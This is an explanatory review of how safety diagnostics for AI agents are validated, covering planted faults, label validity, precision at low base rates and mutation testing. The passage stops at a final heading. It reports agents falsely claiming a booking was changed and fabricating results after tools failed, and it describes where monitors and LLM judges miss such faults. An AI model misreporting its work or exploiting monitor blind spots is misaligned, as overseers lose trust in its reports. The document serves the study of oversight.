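# Validating AI safety diagnostics: planted faults, live deployments and closed evaluation frameworks

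## What is a safety diagnostic, and what does it mean to validate one?

A safety diagnostic is a tool that inspects an AI system, or the record of what the system did, and reports faults or misbehaviour. Many of these systems are *agents*: programs in which a large language model (LLM) works through a task by calling tools such as databases, file systems and payment services. The faults a diagnostic can find depend on when it inspects the system. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for tools that audit agents, groups auditing tasks by the evidence available. Before a run, the only evidence is the agent's declared configuration, which may grant more permissions than the task needs. During the run, a monitor can raise an alarm based on the record so far. Afterwards, an auditor can search the complete *trace*, the recorded sequence of messages, tool calls and results, for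 the step that went wrong. Validating a diagnostic means gathering evidence that it flags faults when they occur and does not flag sound runs.

Suppose a passenger asks an airline's customer-service agent to move a flight from Tuesday to Thursday. The agent calls the booking tool, which returns "success", and tells the passenger that the change has gone through. But the airline's database still has the passenger on the Tuesday flight. The agent looked up the booking again before closing the conversation and ignored the result, which showed Tuesday's date. That result is in the trace, so a trace auditor should detect the error.

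Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, call a failure of this kind a *silent failure*, meaning that the agent misses its goal without an error or a crash. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied a narrower class, *false success*, in which the agent claims to have finished but the state of the environment shows otherwise. In a corpus of 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations, false success made up 36% of all failures and 45% of those in the airline domain. In the booking case, the tool also misleads the agent first. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) covers such cases by corrupting tool results on purpose, and compares explicit errors with calls that succeed but return well-formed, wrong content. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) made tools fail, and between 6% and 26% of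 the affected runs ended with the agent confidently asserting a result it had never obtained.

### Testing the agent and testing the auditor

How often an agent misinforms passengers and how often an auditor notices are separate measurements, and a good result on one is little evidence of a good result on the other. Advani's study includes both. It measured the agents by the share of their failures that were false successes, which ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. Advani then gave a sample of the conversations to LLM judges, a common diagnostic in which a second model reads the transcript and decides whether the agent succeeded. The judges did little better than chance. They treated a confident closing message as evidence that the agent had completed the task, but false successes also contain such messages.

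Suppose the airline's auditor reports nothing for a month. The agent may have made no false claims, or the auditor may be unable to detect them. The only way to tell is to use runs where someone has established by other means whether the agent made a false claim. That independent answer is the *label*. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* makes the same point with a flight booking. The agent may end the transcript by saying it booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

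The silence could also be due to missing evidence. If the agent had never looked up the booking again, the trace would contain the word "success" and nothing to contradict it, so an auditor with access only to that trace could not distinguish the run from a sound one. Zhao and colleagues point out that a record with too little information produces the same poor score as a weak method.

Diagnostics need not involve a language model. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) describes a deterministic detector that checks whether the result of a tool call has the expected relation to the call, and flags results that don't. The detector learns this relation from normal runs or takes it from the tool's published schema. For the airline, a suitable rule would be that a look-up after a successful date change returns the new date.

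### Counting hits and false alarms

Once every run has a label, an auditor's performance fits in a table of four counts. Advani also trained a simple statistical detector on the text of the conversations and had it flag the most suspicious 10% of runs for human review. It caught 72% of the false successes, and half of its flags were correct. Scaled to 1,000 runs and rounded, with honest and ambiguous failures left out, those figures give:

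| | False success | Genuine success | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Auditor flags the run** | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| **Auditor does not flag it** | 20 | 880 | 900 |
| **Total** | 70 | 930 | 1,000 |

Four quantities come out of it:

- *Sensitivity*, which machine-learning papers usually call recall, is the share of real faults that the auditor reports: 50 of 70, or 71%.
- The *false-positive rate* is the share of fault-free runs that it wrongly reports: 50 of 930, or about 5%.
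- *Precision* is the share of its reports that are correct: 50 of 100.
- The *base rate* is how often the fault occurs in the population under examination: 70 in 1,000, or 7%.

The list omits plain accuracy because it doesn't distinguish this detector from an auditor that never flags anything. Both are right about 930 runs in 1,000.

The counts also depend on where the operator sets the threshold. When Advani's detector flagged only 5% of runs, precision rose to 72% and sensitivity fell to 51%. When it flagged 20%, sensitivity reached 89% and precision dropped to 31%. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers often report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen faulty run a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen sound one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Advani's detector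 scored about 0.83 on tasks it had not seen in training, while no LLM judge scored above 0.65 with any prompt Advani tried. A detector with a good AUROC can still have poor precision, because precision falls as the fault becomes rarer.

Someone also has to decide which column of the table each run belongs in. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* reports a kappa of only 0.58 between two LLM judges sorting agents' behaviour into categories, and 0.91 on the same runs when the task was to compare the agent's answer with a known correct one. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is complete agreement. Database checks are more reliable, but they can't always determine the category. Advani could tell from the database that a task had failed, but needed a set of text-matching rules to separate false success from an honest admission of failure. A human check of 200 cases agreed with those rules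 91.5% of the time.

### Two kinds of validity

An auditor can score well on correctly computed counts and still be useless if the test lacks *construct validity*, the property of measuring what it claims to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines construct validity as the degree to which a score supports claims about the phenomenon of interest. Of the 445 LLM benchmarks it reviewed, 53.4% presented evidence of construct validity, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

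CatchBench reports an unusually clear example of the problem in one of its own tasks, which is to spot permissions that an agent does not need. In one of the six sources of configurations, the permission the agent does need always comes first in the list. A rule that looks only at position, ignoring what each permission is called or allows, finds all 510 surplus permissions there with no false alarms. The booking test could go wrong in the same way if faulty conversations happened to run longer than sound ones, since an auditor that only counted steps would then appear to detect faults. This is plausible because the number of steps alone gave an AUROC of 0.716 on the customer-service runs that Naagarajan and Streif examined.

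*External validity* means that a result holds with other agents, in other domains and, above all, in *live deployment*, where the tester has not invented the users or the consequences. Advani's simplest detector, a logistic regression on the words of the closing message, scored 0.85 on unseen tasks when its training data covered all the domains. When it was trained without either the airline or the retail domain and tested on the missing one, it scored about 0.69. Adding 50 to 100 labelled examples of each class from the new domain raised the score to between 0.79 and 0.83. An operator could therefore recover most of the loss, but only if they knew about it and had the labels.

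Less obvious changes can lower a detector's score more. In these benchmarks, a second language model usually plays the customer. Naagarajan and Streif replaced that model and kept the agent's decoding settings the same. The score of a detector based on the conversation's text fell from 0.805 to 0.547, close to guessing, while the score of one based on the agent's internal activations rose from 0.781 to 0.810. Part of the text-based detector's apparent skill had therefore depended on which model played the customer.

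### What a test consists of

Evidence about a diagnostic comes from arranged tests and from real use. A *planted fault* is an error that the tester inserts on purpose, such as making the booking tool return "success" without writing anything, so that the tester knows which runs are faulty and where. Zhao and colleagues plant faults because there are too few labelled failures of the kind they need. A *case study* is a detailed account of one deployment or incident, covering what happened to real passengers and what the auditor reported at the time.

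Seeds and golden runs help to make arranged tests orderly. A *seed* is the number that starts a pseudo-random generator and fixes the sequence it produces. Reusing a seed can make the same customers arrive in the same order twice, though the model's replies may still vary. A *golden run* is a recording of the task without the planted fault, used as the reference for the run with it. The comparison is harder to interpret when two runs without the fault also differ from each other.

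Everything that turns a system into a score makes up the *evaluation framework*. The names vary between authors, and some parts appear twice when the thing under test is itself a tool for judging agents. In the booking test they would be these:

| Part | In the booking test |
|---|---|
| Test cases | The passenger's request, the airline's rules, the starting database and the planted fault |
| Agent and scaffold | The model, with the prompts, tools and feedback loop around it |
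| Harness | The software that runs the conversations and stores the traces |
| Diagnostic under test | The auditor's exact version and instructions, and the part of the trace it receives |
| Labels and grader | The database check that marks a run as faulty, and the rule for matching the auditor's report to that label |
| Threshold | The level of suspicion at which the auditor flags a run |
| Analysis | Which runs count, how the tester averages them, and how much uncertainty remains |

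Any of these can change the result even if the system under test stays the same. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) found errors or ambiguities in 25 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, a widely used customer-service benchmark. The benchmark's strict measure is how often an agent succeeds at a task five times out of five. On this measure, the average across 13 agents rose from 20.8% to 40.0% when the flawed tasks were removed.

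A reader therefore needs more than the score to check a claim. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) lists what is needed for a claim that a model refuses harmful requests: the prompt set, the judge's protocol, the version identifier and the scoring rubric. A framework is *closed* when outsiders cannot inspect or run some essential part of it.

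### Repeatability, reproducibility, replicability

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main learned society in computing, has three standard terms for getting the same result again. *Repeatability* means that the same team gets it with the same setup. *Reproducibility* means that a different team gets it with the original team's materials, and *replicability* means that a different team gets it with materials it has developed independently. ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) swapped the definitions of the last two to match usage in other sciences, so older papers may use them the other way round. The numbers don't have to be identical for any of the three. *Artifact Review and Badging* (2020), the earlier version of ACM's rules, requires agreement within a tolerance suited to the type of experiment, close enough that the main claims stand.

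None of them establishes validity either. Some τ-bench airline tasks are impossible by design, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the benchmark expects the agent to decline. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, tested an agent that returns empty responses and found that it passed 38% of the tasks, more than an agent built on GPT-4o. Anyone with the benchmark can reproduce that score, but it doesn't measure skill at handling bookings.

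Replication is the most demanding of the three. Building everything afresh can expose such flaws, but not when both teams share the mistaken convention. One example is the task of naming the step at which a run went wrong. Naagarajan and Streif found that a rule which always names the last step, without reading the run, was correct 67% to 96% of the time on their data. Most failures there were omissions, in which the agent gave up. Such runs have no decisive step, and the convention is to label one near the end. Re-running the agent's actions could confirm a decisive step in 66 of 596 failures, and on those the rule did about as well as chance. A second team could collect new runs, write new code, adopt the same convention and replicate the high score.

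The same thing could happen in the airline example. Suppose two teams each build a booking simulator and label a run as faulty only when a tool returns an error. Both will label the run that left the Tuesday booking unchanged as sound. An auditor that only searches traces for error messages will then achieve full sensitivity with no false alarms whenever the first team reruns its test, when the second team runs the first team's code, and when the second team uses its own simulator. The auditor will still miss the unchanged booking, which leaves the passenger without a seat on Thursday.

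## How are diagnostics tested on planted faults, and when can the labels be trusted?

A tester who plants a fault doesn't have to search for one. In the airline example, the failed date change produces no error message, so someone working with real conversations would have to compare the agent's claims with the booking database before scoring an auditor. If the tester makes the booking tool return "success" without saving the change, they know from the start which run is faulty and at which step. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) plants this fault in τ-bench's airline tasks by suppressing a requested change to a reservation and leaving the tool's success message in place.

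### From a clean run to a score

The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a task that the agent completes correctly. He and colleagues planted a fault only where the same agent had already solved the unaltered task, which leaves fewer other explanations for a failure.
2. Insert one fault at a known point and log the change.
3. Run the diagnostic on the result without giving it the log. Run it on fault-free cases too, since otherwise there is no false-positive rate.
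4. Compare its reports with the log. If the diagnostic only sorts runs into faulty and sound, the comparison fills in the table of four counts. If it names a step, the usual score is the share of runs in which it names the altered one.

Testers carry out the second step in two ways. One, used by Zhao and colleagues, is to edit finished recordings. They took successful runs from SWE-Gym, a collection of software-engineering tasks, and changed the record of which earlier event a step depended on. This takes little effort, but no later step in the recording reacts to the fault. The other, used by He and colleagues, is to intervene while the agent is working, so the agent can notice the problem, work around it or pass it on. This is closer to what an auditor would face in use, but it makes the label harder to interpret, because the tester controls only what the tool returns, not what the agent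 does with it.

Researchers plant faults mainly because labelled real ones are scarce. For CatchBench, Zhao and colleagues had only 126 runs with natural failures in which people had marked the decisive mistake. GPT-5.5 named the right step in 45.2% of them and the next three models in 40.5% to 42.1%, but 126 runs are too few to establish which of the four is best. In the recorded customer-service runs, by contrast, there were 2,077 places to plant one particular kind of fault. Anomaly-detection researchers had faced the same shortage, and CatchBench follows their practice of planting anomalies in real data.

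The other advantage of planting faults is that the label comes from the tester's own change, so it doesn't depend on an annotator's judgement or on another detector. But the tester knows only that they made a particular change at a particular step. Readers usually take the label to mean that the agent went wrong there, and that an auditor which flags the step has recognised the error, but neither necessarily follows.

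### Five tests, and a planted set that failed

Testers can accidentally mark the faults they plant. Suppose the altered booking tool returns "success" but omits the confirmation number that accompanies every genuine success. An auditor that only checks for missing confirmation numbers will find every planted fault in the test but miss any real failure that includes the number.

Zhao and colleagues set five conditions that a planted fault must meet before its scores count as evidence:

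1. The fault corresponds to a documented way in which agents fail.
2. No baseline that relies only on how the tester built the data can detect it trivially.
3. Runs with the fault remain statistically comparable to runs without it.
4. The labels don't depend on any detector.
5. People confirm that the fault is real, in data that leaves no loopholes.

They then applied these conditions to their own data. Their first planted set contains two faults. In a *stale-state read*, a step that depended on the latest version of a file now depends on an earlier one. In *dropped grounding*, a step loses a link to something it needed. The design had already ruled out some shortcuts. Redirecting a link leaves the number of links unchanged, so counting links doesn't reveal the fault. The list of candidate steps also comes from the unedited run, so a step that has lost its link stays on the list.

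In the unedited records, the earlier event that a step may link to follows a regular pattern. The edited link breaks this pattern, so one marker of the planted faults remained. A baseline that checks only for the broken pattern detects the planted faults perfectly, without testing whether the agent used out-of-date information. The set therefore fails the second condition.

The tools that CatchBench scored fell far below the baseline. The best of them named the altered step in 31% of 188 runs, compared with 3% for guessing. The test is still flawed, because nobody can tell how much of the 31% comes from recognising stale information and how much from partly detecting the broken pattern. A new detector trained on this set could also reach a perfect score by learning the pattern alone.

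For a second set, Zhao and colleagues changed a value in a τ-bench tool call and then rebuilt all the links from the altered record, which removes the marker. They could plant very few stale-state reads this way because they found only 16 suitable places, in 6 of the 660 runs. Dropped grounding was far easier to plant, and their checks found no shortcuts in those faults. But they had not shown that the checks were sensitive enough to detect one, so they recorded the first three conditions as undetermined. Both sets meet the fourth condition but still lack the human confirmation that the fifth requires.

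Zhao and colleagues therefore don't count any score on their planted data as evidence, including scores on the second set, where no problem has been shown. That seems right, because failing to find shortcuts is only weak evidence that there are none if the search might have missed them.

Shortcuts can get into data that nobody has deliberately corrupted. CatchBench's separate collection of agent configurations contains the 510 excess permissions that a rule could find from declaration order alone. They come from InjecAgent, a benchmark of attacks on agents, and the collection script always listed the user's tool before the attacker's tools. An LLM judge that played no part in the labelling scored 0.990 on the InjecAgent data on F1, a measure that combines precision and sensitivity. It scored between 0.362 and 0.744 on the three sources labelled by other models.

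The judge may have recognised the attacker's tools, or it may have picked up on the order of the permissions. Its score can't show which, because a rule that keeps the first permission and flags the rest also gets 1.000 on this source. Zhao and colleagues recommend running this rule on each source separately. A pooled score would have hidden the problem, since the rule is perfect on no other source.

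### Inserting a fault and meeting the hazard

Even a planted fault that leaves no marker can be a poor label, because it may never cause the situation the tester intended. *EAST* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests robot controllers in simulation, where it can provoke accidents without endangering anyone. It records separately whether a fault took effect and whether the robot met the hazard the fault was supposed to create.

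Suppose the fault makes one robot arm release a block before the other arm grips it. If the first arm never picks up the block, the altered timing is active but no handover happens. The run then contains a verified fault but shows nothing about how the robot handles an early release.

Tian and colleagues planted eight kinds of fault, with 200 runs of each, across six manipulation tasks and two controllers. They checked from the simulator's records that the fault had taken effect in all 1,600 runs. The outcomes were:

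| Outcome of the injected run | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Robot met the hazard and broke a safety rule | 699 | 43.7% |
| Robot met the hazard without breaking a safety rule | 531 | 33.2% |
| Robot failed the task in an ordinary way, with no confirmed exposure to the hazard | 370 | 23.1% |
| **Total** | 1,600 | 100% |

The share of runs that reached the hazard depended heavily on the fault. It was 51.5% when a gripper command was overridden, 58% when an object was moved, and 100% for the early handover. All 200 early-handover runs came from a single task and ended in a safety violation. Without them, the overall violation rate falls from 43.7% to 36%, so the overall rate reflects the mix of faults as much as the controllers.

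The choice of label matters just as much for a diagnostic. A monitor that flagged the 699 runs with a safety violation and no others would have a sensitivity of 100% if the label is "the robot broke a safety rule", 57% if it is "the robot met the hazard", and 44% if it is "the tester inserted a fault". An engineer looking for defective grippers might want the last label. Scoring a safety monitor against it would count as misses 531 runs where the robot coped with the hazard and 370 where it never met the hazard.

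Task success is not a reliable label for whether a run was sound, because a robot can break a safety rule and still complete its task. In a separate comparison of testing methods, Tian and colleagues found 281 runs in which this happened. In one of them, they reversed the instruction to place a container on a plate. The robot first released the container outside the permitted distance from the plate's centre, then carried on until the task check reported success.

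Each injected run had a matching no-fault control in which the intervention changed nothing. None of these 1,600 controls produced a report of a safety failure, and neither did 600 clean runs in the later comparison. EAST's definition of a safety failure requires confirmed exposure to the targeted hazard, and the clean runs recorded no exposures, so their zero follows from the definition. The zero in the matched controls may partly do so too. A more informative control would count how often the safety rules fire in clean runs regardless of exposure.

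### What the agent could have known

With language-model agents, the tester also has to consider what the agent saw. In the airline example, the agent may run the look-up that shows Tuesday's date before it tells the passenger that the change went through, afterwards, or not at all. The planted fault and the false claim are the same in all three cases, but only in the first did the agent ignore evidence it already had.

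He and colleagues define three times in each run to keep these cases apart:

- *Fault delivery* is the step at which the agent receives the false information, such as the tool's "success".
- *Evidence arrival* is the earliest step by which the agent has seen enough to refute that information. If this never happens, the time is infinite.
- *First use* is the first message, tool call or handoff after delivery that depends on the affected fact, whether the agent gets the fact right or wrong.

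Related information doesn't always count as evidence against a planted false statement. For example, one fault changes an option on an ordered product. The shop's catalogue shows which options exist, but it refutes the altered one only after the run has established which version of the product the customer ordered. The evidence must also come from a source the tester didn't alter and be at least as authoritative as the false statement.

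He and colleagues included a case only if they could show that the agent had a legitimate way to obtain the evidence before first use. This gave 120 cases, 30 for each of four faults, and 1,191 faulted runs across five agent configurations. These counts don't measure how often agents disregard evidence, because an agent that could have obtained the evidence didn't necessarily do so.

For two of the faults, the evidence against the false information arrives with it. One of them moves a return flight to an earlier date, but the unaltered outbound flight in the same record shows that the new date is impossible. Agents accepted the false date in all 149 runs in the main analysis. This strongly supports the claim that they relied on false information despite having evidence against it, at least for this fault.

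The suppressed reservation change is different, since the agent has to look for the evidence. He and colleagues analysed 141 runs of it, using the first repetition of each case. In 101 of these the agent *adopted* the fault, meaning that it treated the change as made. Their published shares for each agent give this breakdown:

| When refuting evidence appeared | Runs | Runs in which the agent adopted the fault |
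|---|---|---|
| Before first use | 57 | 17 |
| After first use | 27 | 27 |
| Never | 57 | 57 |
| **Total** | 141 | 101 |

The 101 adoptions support the claim that the false "success" spread into what agents said or did. Refuting evidence appeared at some point in 44 of them, which shows only that adoption and evidence occurred in the same run. In 17 of the 44, the evidence appeared before the agent first used the false information, and only these support the claim that agents relied on a fault despite timely evidence. In the other 27, the agent used the information before anything contradicted it, so one can reasonably criticise it for not checking sooner, but not for overlooking evidence it had already seen.

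The adoption rate also depends on which runs are counted. Agents adopted the fault in 72% of all 141 runs, but in only 30% of the 57 where the evidence came first. This doesn't show that the evidence caused the difference, because an agent that checks its work may differ in other ways from one that doesn't. He and colleagues call such comparisons descriptive.

Results for individual agents can be even more misleading. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra both adopted the fault in every run, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro saw no refuting evidence in its 30 runs, and GPT-5.6 Terra saw it in time in only 2 of 25. The 100% adoption rate is accurate for both, but it is almost no evidence of how either responds to contradiction. The pattern also depends on the test's interface. When He and colleagues removed a cue to read the reservation back, the number of runs with timely evidence fell from 54 of 115 to none,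 and the number with adoption rose from 76 to 115.

The timing of the evidence also matters later in the run. By the end, 26 of the 27 agents that saw the evidence late had stopped endorsing the false information, while 14 of the 17 that had the evidence in time and adopted the fault anyway were still endorsing it. An auditor that reads only the closing message would therefore miss nearly all the late cases, even though the passenger may already have acted on the first answer.

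### Detecting the fault or detecting the mistake

He and colleagues also tested automated diagnostics on 120 of the faulted runs and 40 clean ones. Three reviewers had independently labelled each of these faulted runs for whether the agent relied on the false information and, if so, where it first did. A fourth reviewer settled their disagreements.

One diagnostic learns rules that hold in clean database records and flags violations of them. It flagged none of the 40 clean runs, but it flagged 29 of the 32 runs in which a fault was present and the agent had not relied on it. Those 29 flags are correct if the label records whether the tester planted a fault, but they are false alarms if it records whether the agent made a mistake. Under the second label, the false-positive rate on those 32 runs is 91%.

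LLM judges had a milder form of the same problem. One judge, which was told what the fault was and what would refute it, classified 20 faulted runs in which the agent had not relied on the fault, and wrongly flagged 16 of them. It also flagged 5 of 32 clean runs. A test that includes only clean runs and runs in which the agent relied on the fault would miss most of these errors, because it leaves out runs in which something goes wrong and the agent handles it properly. Those are the runs an airline would least want to send to a human reviewer.

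Naming the step was even harder. AgentRx, a published method for diagnosing failed agent runs, found the exact step of first reliance in 51% of the adopted cases when He and colleagues gave it the description of the fault. The rule-learning diagnostic never found the exact step, but came within one step about half the time. The diagnostics missed partly because they often point to where the bad data appeared, while the label marks where the agent first acted on it. The same output from a diagnostic that finds the bad data would score higher if the label marked the insertion point.

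The results also depended on whether the trace contained refuting evidence. AgentRx detected 93% of adoptions when that evidence arrived before first use, 90% when it arrived afterwards, and 9% when it never appeared. The mix of agents in a test can therefore raise or lower a diagnostic's measured sensitivity, because an agent that habitually checks its work is more likely to leave refuting evidence in the trace.

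### When one model family writes the test and marks it

In all these experiments, the label comes from outside the diagnostic, whether from an edited record, a simulator's state or a group of reviewers. If a language model assigns the label instead, the test may end up measuring whether models agree with each other.

In 661 of CatchBench's 1,187 agent configurations, a permission counts as excess only if two models both flag it. Either model would achieve perfect sensitivity if tested on these configurations, because it has already flagged every excess permission in the answer key. Zhao and colleagues therefore scored a third model that had not contributed to the labels. They caution that even models from different companies may share preferences, so using a third model reduces the circularity but may not remove it.

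Wang, Singhal and colleagues (2025) relied much more heavily on models in *MI9*, a framework for supervising agents while they run, developed largely at the bank Barclays. It tracks events such as tool calls, memory reads and changes of goal, and can restrict an agent that breaks a rule. In a test on 1,033 synthetic scenarios, its detection rate was 99.81%, compared with 93.98% and 68.52% for two combinations of existing tools.

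In that test, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the scenarios and judged the results, and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the governance logs. A language model calculated the final metrics by following fixed rules. No real agent carried out the tasks.

Wang and colleagues give sensible reasons for using a synthetic test. Some failures are hard to isolate in the logs of real agents, and the rarest and most serious may not appear at all in a limited sample. With a controlled set, testers can produce such cases on purpose and repeat the evaluation. As precautions, they ran the generator and the judge as separate instances with separate prompts, kept the labels hidden from the judge, and tested every framework on the same scenarios with the same scoring rubric. They also released the prompts and scripts.

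These precautions stop the answers from leaking directly, but they don't deal with what the models have in common. If Gemini tends to write privilege escalation as an obvious sequence of request, refusal and workaround, another instance of Gemini will probably recognise that sequence. A real escalation that looks different would never enter the test, so the detection rate can't reflect it. The experiment doesn't measure this effect, which could be small. But a score of 99.81% gives little reassurance when the same family of models writes the violations and judges whether a framework has caught them.

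Another weakness of the comparison with other tools is that the generator wrote its traces in MI9's own event format, which includes goal changes and memory reads. Wang and colleagues attribute the weakest competitor's result to its failure to capture such events, where they say most violations originate. That may be true of real agents too, but in this test MI9's designers also chose the format in which the violations would appear.

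Its reported false-positive rate of 0.0121% is really one minus precision, because Wang and colleagues divide false alarms by all the detections a framework claims. They could have calculated a false-positive rate in the usual sense from the 362 scenarios in the data that had no attack.

They accept that the synthetic results need validation in live production, where agents behave in more complex and less predictable ways. Having people independently label a sample of the existing logs would be a much cheaper first step. In SSCBench, reviewers agreed on whether the agent had adopted the fault with a kappa of 0.97 before they settled their disagreements, and the benchmark's automatic labels matched their final answers in 111 of 120 runs.

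## Do results on planted faults carry over to real ones?

An airline that uses the auditor on real conversations faces different conditions from those in a planted-fault test, even if the test's labels are sound (every fault took effect, none left a marker, and reviewers agree about which runs went wrong). Real faults are much rarer than planted ones, occur in different proportions, and may be easier or harder to notice. The conversations without faults are also messier, and some real faults will be of a kind that no tester thought to plant.

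### The same auditor when faults are rare

Rarity is the easiest of these differences to deal with, because its effect on precision is a matter of arithmetic. Take an auditor with a sensitivity of 95% and a false-positive rate of 5%, and suppose that only 30 in every 100,000 real conversations contain the fault:

| Per 100,000 conversations | Benchmark, half faulty | Real use |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 50,000 | 30 |
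| Correct reports | 47,500 | 28.5 |
| False reports | 2,500 | 4,998.5 |
| **Precision** | 95% | 0.6% |

The auditor itself is the same in both columns. It catches 95% of the faults and wrongly flags 5% of the sound conversations, but in real use there are far more sound conversations to flag. With sensitivity *s*, false-positive rate *f* and base rate *p*, the general formula is:

precision = *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

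Better sensitivity would barely help, because an auditor that caught all 30 faults would still have a precision of 0.6%. For half its reports to be correct at its current sensitivity, the auditor could wrongly flag no more than 28.5 of the 99,970 sound conversations, a false-positive rate of just under 0.03%.

Showing that an auditor is that accurate takes many sound runs. If it raises no false alarms in *n* of them, the upper 95% confidence limit on its false-positive rate is roughly 3/*n*, so the airline would need about 10,500 sound runs with no false alarms. The rule-learning diagnostic that He and colleagues tested flagged none of 40 sound runs, which is still compatible with a false-positive rate of 7%.

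An auditor with a precision of 0.6% can still be useful as a first filter. Staff would read about 5,000 conversations instead of 100,000 and miss only 5% of the faults. If a second auditor with the same error rates checked the flagged conversations, precision would rise to about 10% as long as the two made their mistakes independently, which two language models reading the same transcript probably wouldn't.

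Benchmarks seldom report what a reader needs for this calculation. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass/fail rates. The paper objects to calling such a rate a probability of unsafe behaviour, and recommends combining it with an estimate of how often the relevant situation occurs in use. In its worked example, systems with similar benchmark scores differ by an order of magnitude in their implied risk in deployment.

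The severity of a missed fault matters too. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguished between levels of severity, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for the levels they chose. An auditor that misses one fault in 20 may be acceptable if the faults it misses are wrong seat numbers, but not if they are cancelled tickets.

### Different faults and different sound runs

The calculation also assumes that the 95% and the 5% stay the same in real use. Sensitivity is an average over kinds of fault, weighted by how often each occurs in the test. AgentRx detected 93% of the agents' errors in SSCBench when evidence refuting them arrived in time, and 9% when it never arrived. If the evidence arrived in time for 80% of the errors in a deployment and never arrived for the other 20%, AgentRx's sensitivity would be about 76%. If those proportions were reversed, it would be about 26%.

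An operator who knows how common each kind of fault is among real faults can reweight the test results to match, as long as the results are broken down by kind. This assumes that planted and real faults of the same kind are equally easy to detect.

The false-positive rate depends on what the sound runs contain. The same rule-learning diagnostic flagged 29 of the 32 runs in which the agent had coped with a planted fault. If 1% of the airline's conversations contain a glitch that the agent handles well, and the diagnostic flags them at the same rate, it would raise about 900 false alarms per 100,000 conversations, even if it flagged no other sound conversations. With 28.5 correct reports, its precision would be about 3%.

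No reweighting can account for a kind of fault that is missing from the test. Yu and colleagues sorted the 210 benchmarks by the risks they test for. They classed 170 (81%) as testing for known risks with predetermined triggers, such as a fixed list of jailbreak prompts. Another 33 tested for new instances of risks that researchers already understood in outline. Five covered problems that are well documented elsewhere in machine learning but seldom treated as safety problems, and two had designs that could reveal wholly unforeseen behaviour. Only 72 of the 210 stated which risks they left out.

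Testers can plant only faults that someone has thought of, so a high score is little evidence that the auditor will catch others. They can find more faults to test by looking for unfamiliar failures in real records, but they then need to plant versions of each new fault before they can measure how often the auditor catches it.

### Mutants and real bugs in ordinary software

Software engineers have worked for decades on whether a test suite that catches artificial bugs will also catch real ones. The test suite here corresponds to the auditor. In *mutation testing*, a program makes small changes to working code, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus sign or deleting a statement. Each altered version is a *mutant*. A test suite *kills* a mutant if one of its tests gives a different result on the altered code, and its *mutation score* is the share of mutants it kills.

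Early evidence was encouraging. Andrews (2005) compared mutants with real faults in several programs and concluded that the two were similar. Faults planted by hand were different, and seemed harder to detect than real ones. So planted faults don't always make a diagnostic look better than it is. A shortcut like those in CatchBench makes a planted fault too easy to find, but someone trying to write a subtle fault may produce one that is harder to spot than programmers' real mistakes.

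In *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) ran a much larger test on five open-source Java programs. They started with 1,179 code changes that developers had marked as bug fixes. They discarded changes that would not compile, changes whose bug they could not reproduce with a test, and changes they could not separate from unrelated edits. This left 357 real faults. They also generated 230,000 mutants from the repaired programs.

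For each real fault, they built pairs of test suites that differed by a single test, the one that exposed the fault. If the extra test also kills mutants that the rest of the suite missed, then an engineer trying to kill those mutants might have written a test that caught the real bug. Engineers call such a fault *coupled* to mutants. The results were:

| Relation to mutants | Share of the 357 real faults |
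|---|---|
| Coupled to mutants from common types of change | 73% |
| Would need a new or stronger type of change | 10% |
| Not coupled to mutants | 17% |

Mutation scores were also a better guide to real-fault detection than statement coverage, the share of a program's statements that the tests execute. This is good evidence that artificial faults can stand in for many real ones, but it applies only to faults that developers had noticed, repaired and could reproduce with a test. The sample could not include faults that nobody had noticed, and those may well be the least like mutants.

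Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018), in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, objected that Just and colleagues had not controlled for the size of the test suites. A larger suite detects more mutants and more real bugs because it has more tests, so the two counts can rise together even if mutants are poor stand-ins for real faults. When they held suite size constant on large C and Java programs, the correlation was weak. Fewer than 1% of the mutants behaved like the real faults, and the rest added noise to the score.

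The same problem can arise with auditors. An auditor that flags more runs will catch more planted faults and more real ones, so detection rates for the two could correlate strongly across auditors just because their thresholds differ. Comparing auditors at the same false-positive rate removes this source of correlation.

Papadakis and colleagues found that test suites with the highest mutation scores detected significantly more real faults than randomly chosen suites of the same size. Planted faults can therefore help someone improve a test even if its mutation score is a poor predictor of how many real faults it will find.

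Evidence from industry also supports using mutants as stand-ins for real faults. *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (2021) examined whether mutants are coupled to real faults in a system that shows developers only one mutant per line of code, because evaluating them all would take too many resources. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski, 2025) reports that the work at Google found that tests written to kill mutants also detect real bugs in production systems.

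### Mutants and real bugs in neural networks

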